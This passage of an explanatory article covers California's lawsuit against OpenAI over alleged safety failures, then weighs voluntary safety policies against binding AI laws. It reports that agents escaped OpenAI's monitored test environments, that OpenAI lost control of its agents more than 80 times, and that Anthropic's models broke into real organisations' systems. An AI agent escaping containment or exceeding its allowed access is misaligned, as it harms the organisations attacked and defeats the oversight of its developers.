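The first claim is that customers and the public were entitled to rely on OpenAI's safety assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but it failed to follow its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. If the court agrees, a company could be liable for misleading safety statements even where no AI law applies.

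The second claim is about the danger itself and doesn't depend on any promise. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that unsafe testing could harm the companies, public bodies and people who depend on the internet more than it benefits society.

The complaint also includes a new figure from OpenAI, which told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

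OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri objects in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations' systems, which supports his point, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

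The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, but an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

The case also shows how little an outsider may be able to learn, since a researcher without subpoena power can expect to get less than the state did. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

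### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Companies can revise their policies quickly. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in about five months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. If abilities double every four months, they grow about 25-fold over that period. A law that had named a specific test in 2025, such as SWE-bench Verified, would now require companies to report a score that means very little.

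Developers also know more than legislators about how to test their models. They can see which methods still bring out new abilities and which tests have become too easy, and they can try a new approach without waiting for a legislature to vote.

A company that can tighten a voluntary policy in a week can loosen it just as fast, and has the most reason to do so when a competitor is ahead. Voluntary promises also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Eight signatories of the Seoul commitments haven't published a framework of the kind METR compares, and they have faced no obvious consequences. A binding rule can place the same burden on every company it covers, which greatly weakens the collective-action argument.

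The companies themselves now make a version of this argument. Anthropic wants governments to adopt rules that become stricter as the risk rises. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that the common thresholds OpenAI proposed on 30 November are partly meant to protect cautious companies from a commercial disadvantage.

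The argument for binding rules is strongest for duties that change little as the technology develops. A law can set a maximum interval between tests, require results by the day of release, make companies explain every change to their policies, and give an auditor access to the test records. Legislators can write these rules without knowing which hacking test is currently best. Developers can keep choosing the tests and elicitation methods, as long as they publish their choices and an outside expert can challenge them.

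Such rules would still have gaps. A state can't easily enforce them against a developer that does no business there, and small companies may fall below a law's size threshold. A regulator also needs staff who can tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one, and the companies and independent evaluators are trying to hire the same people.
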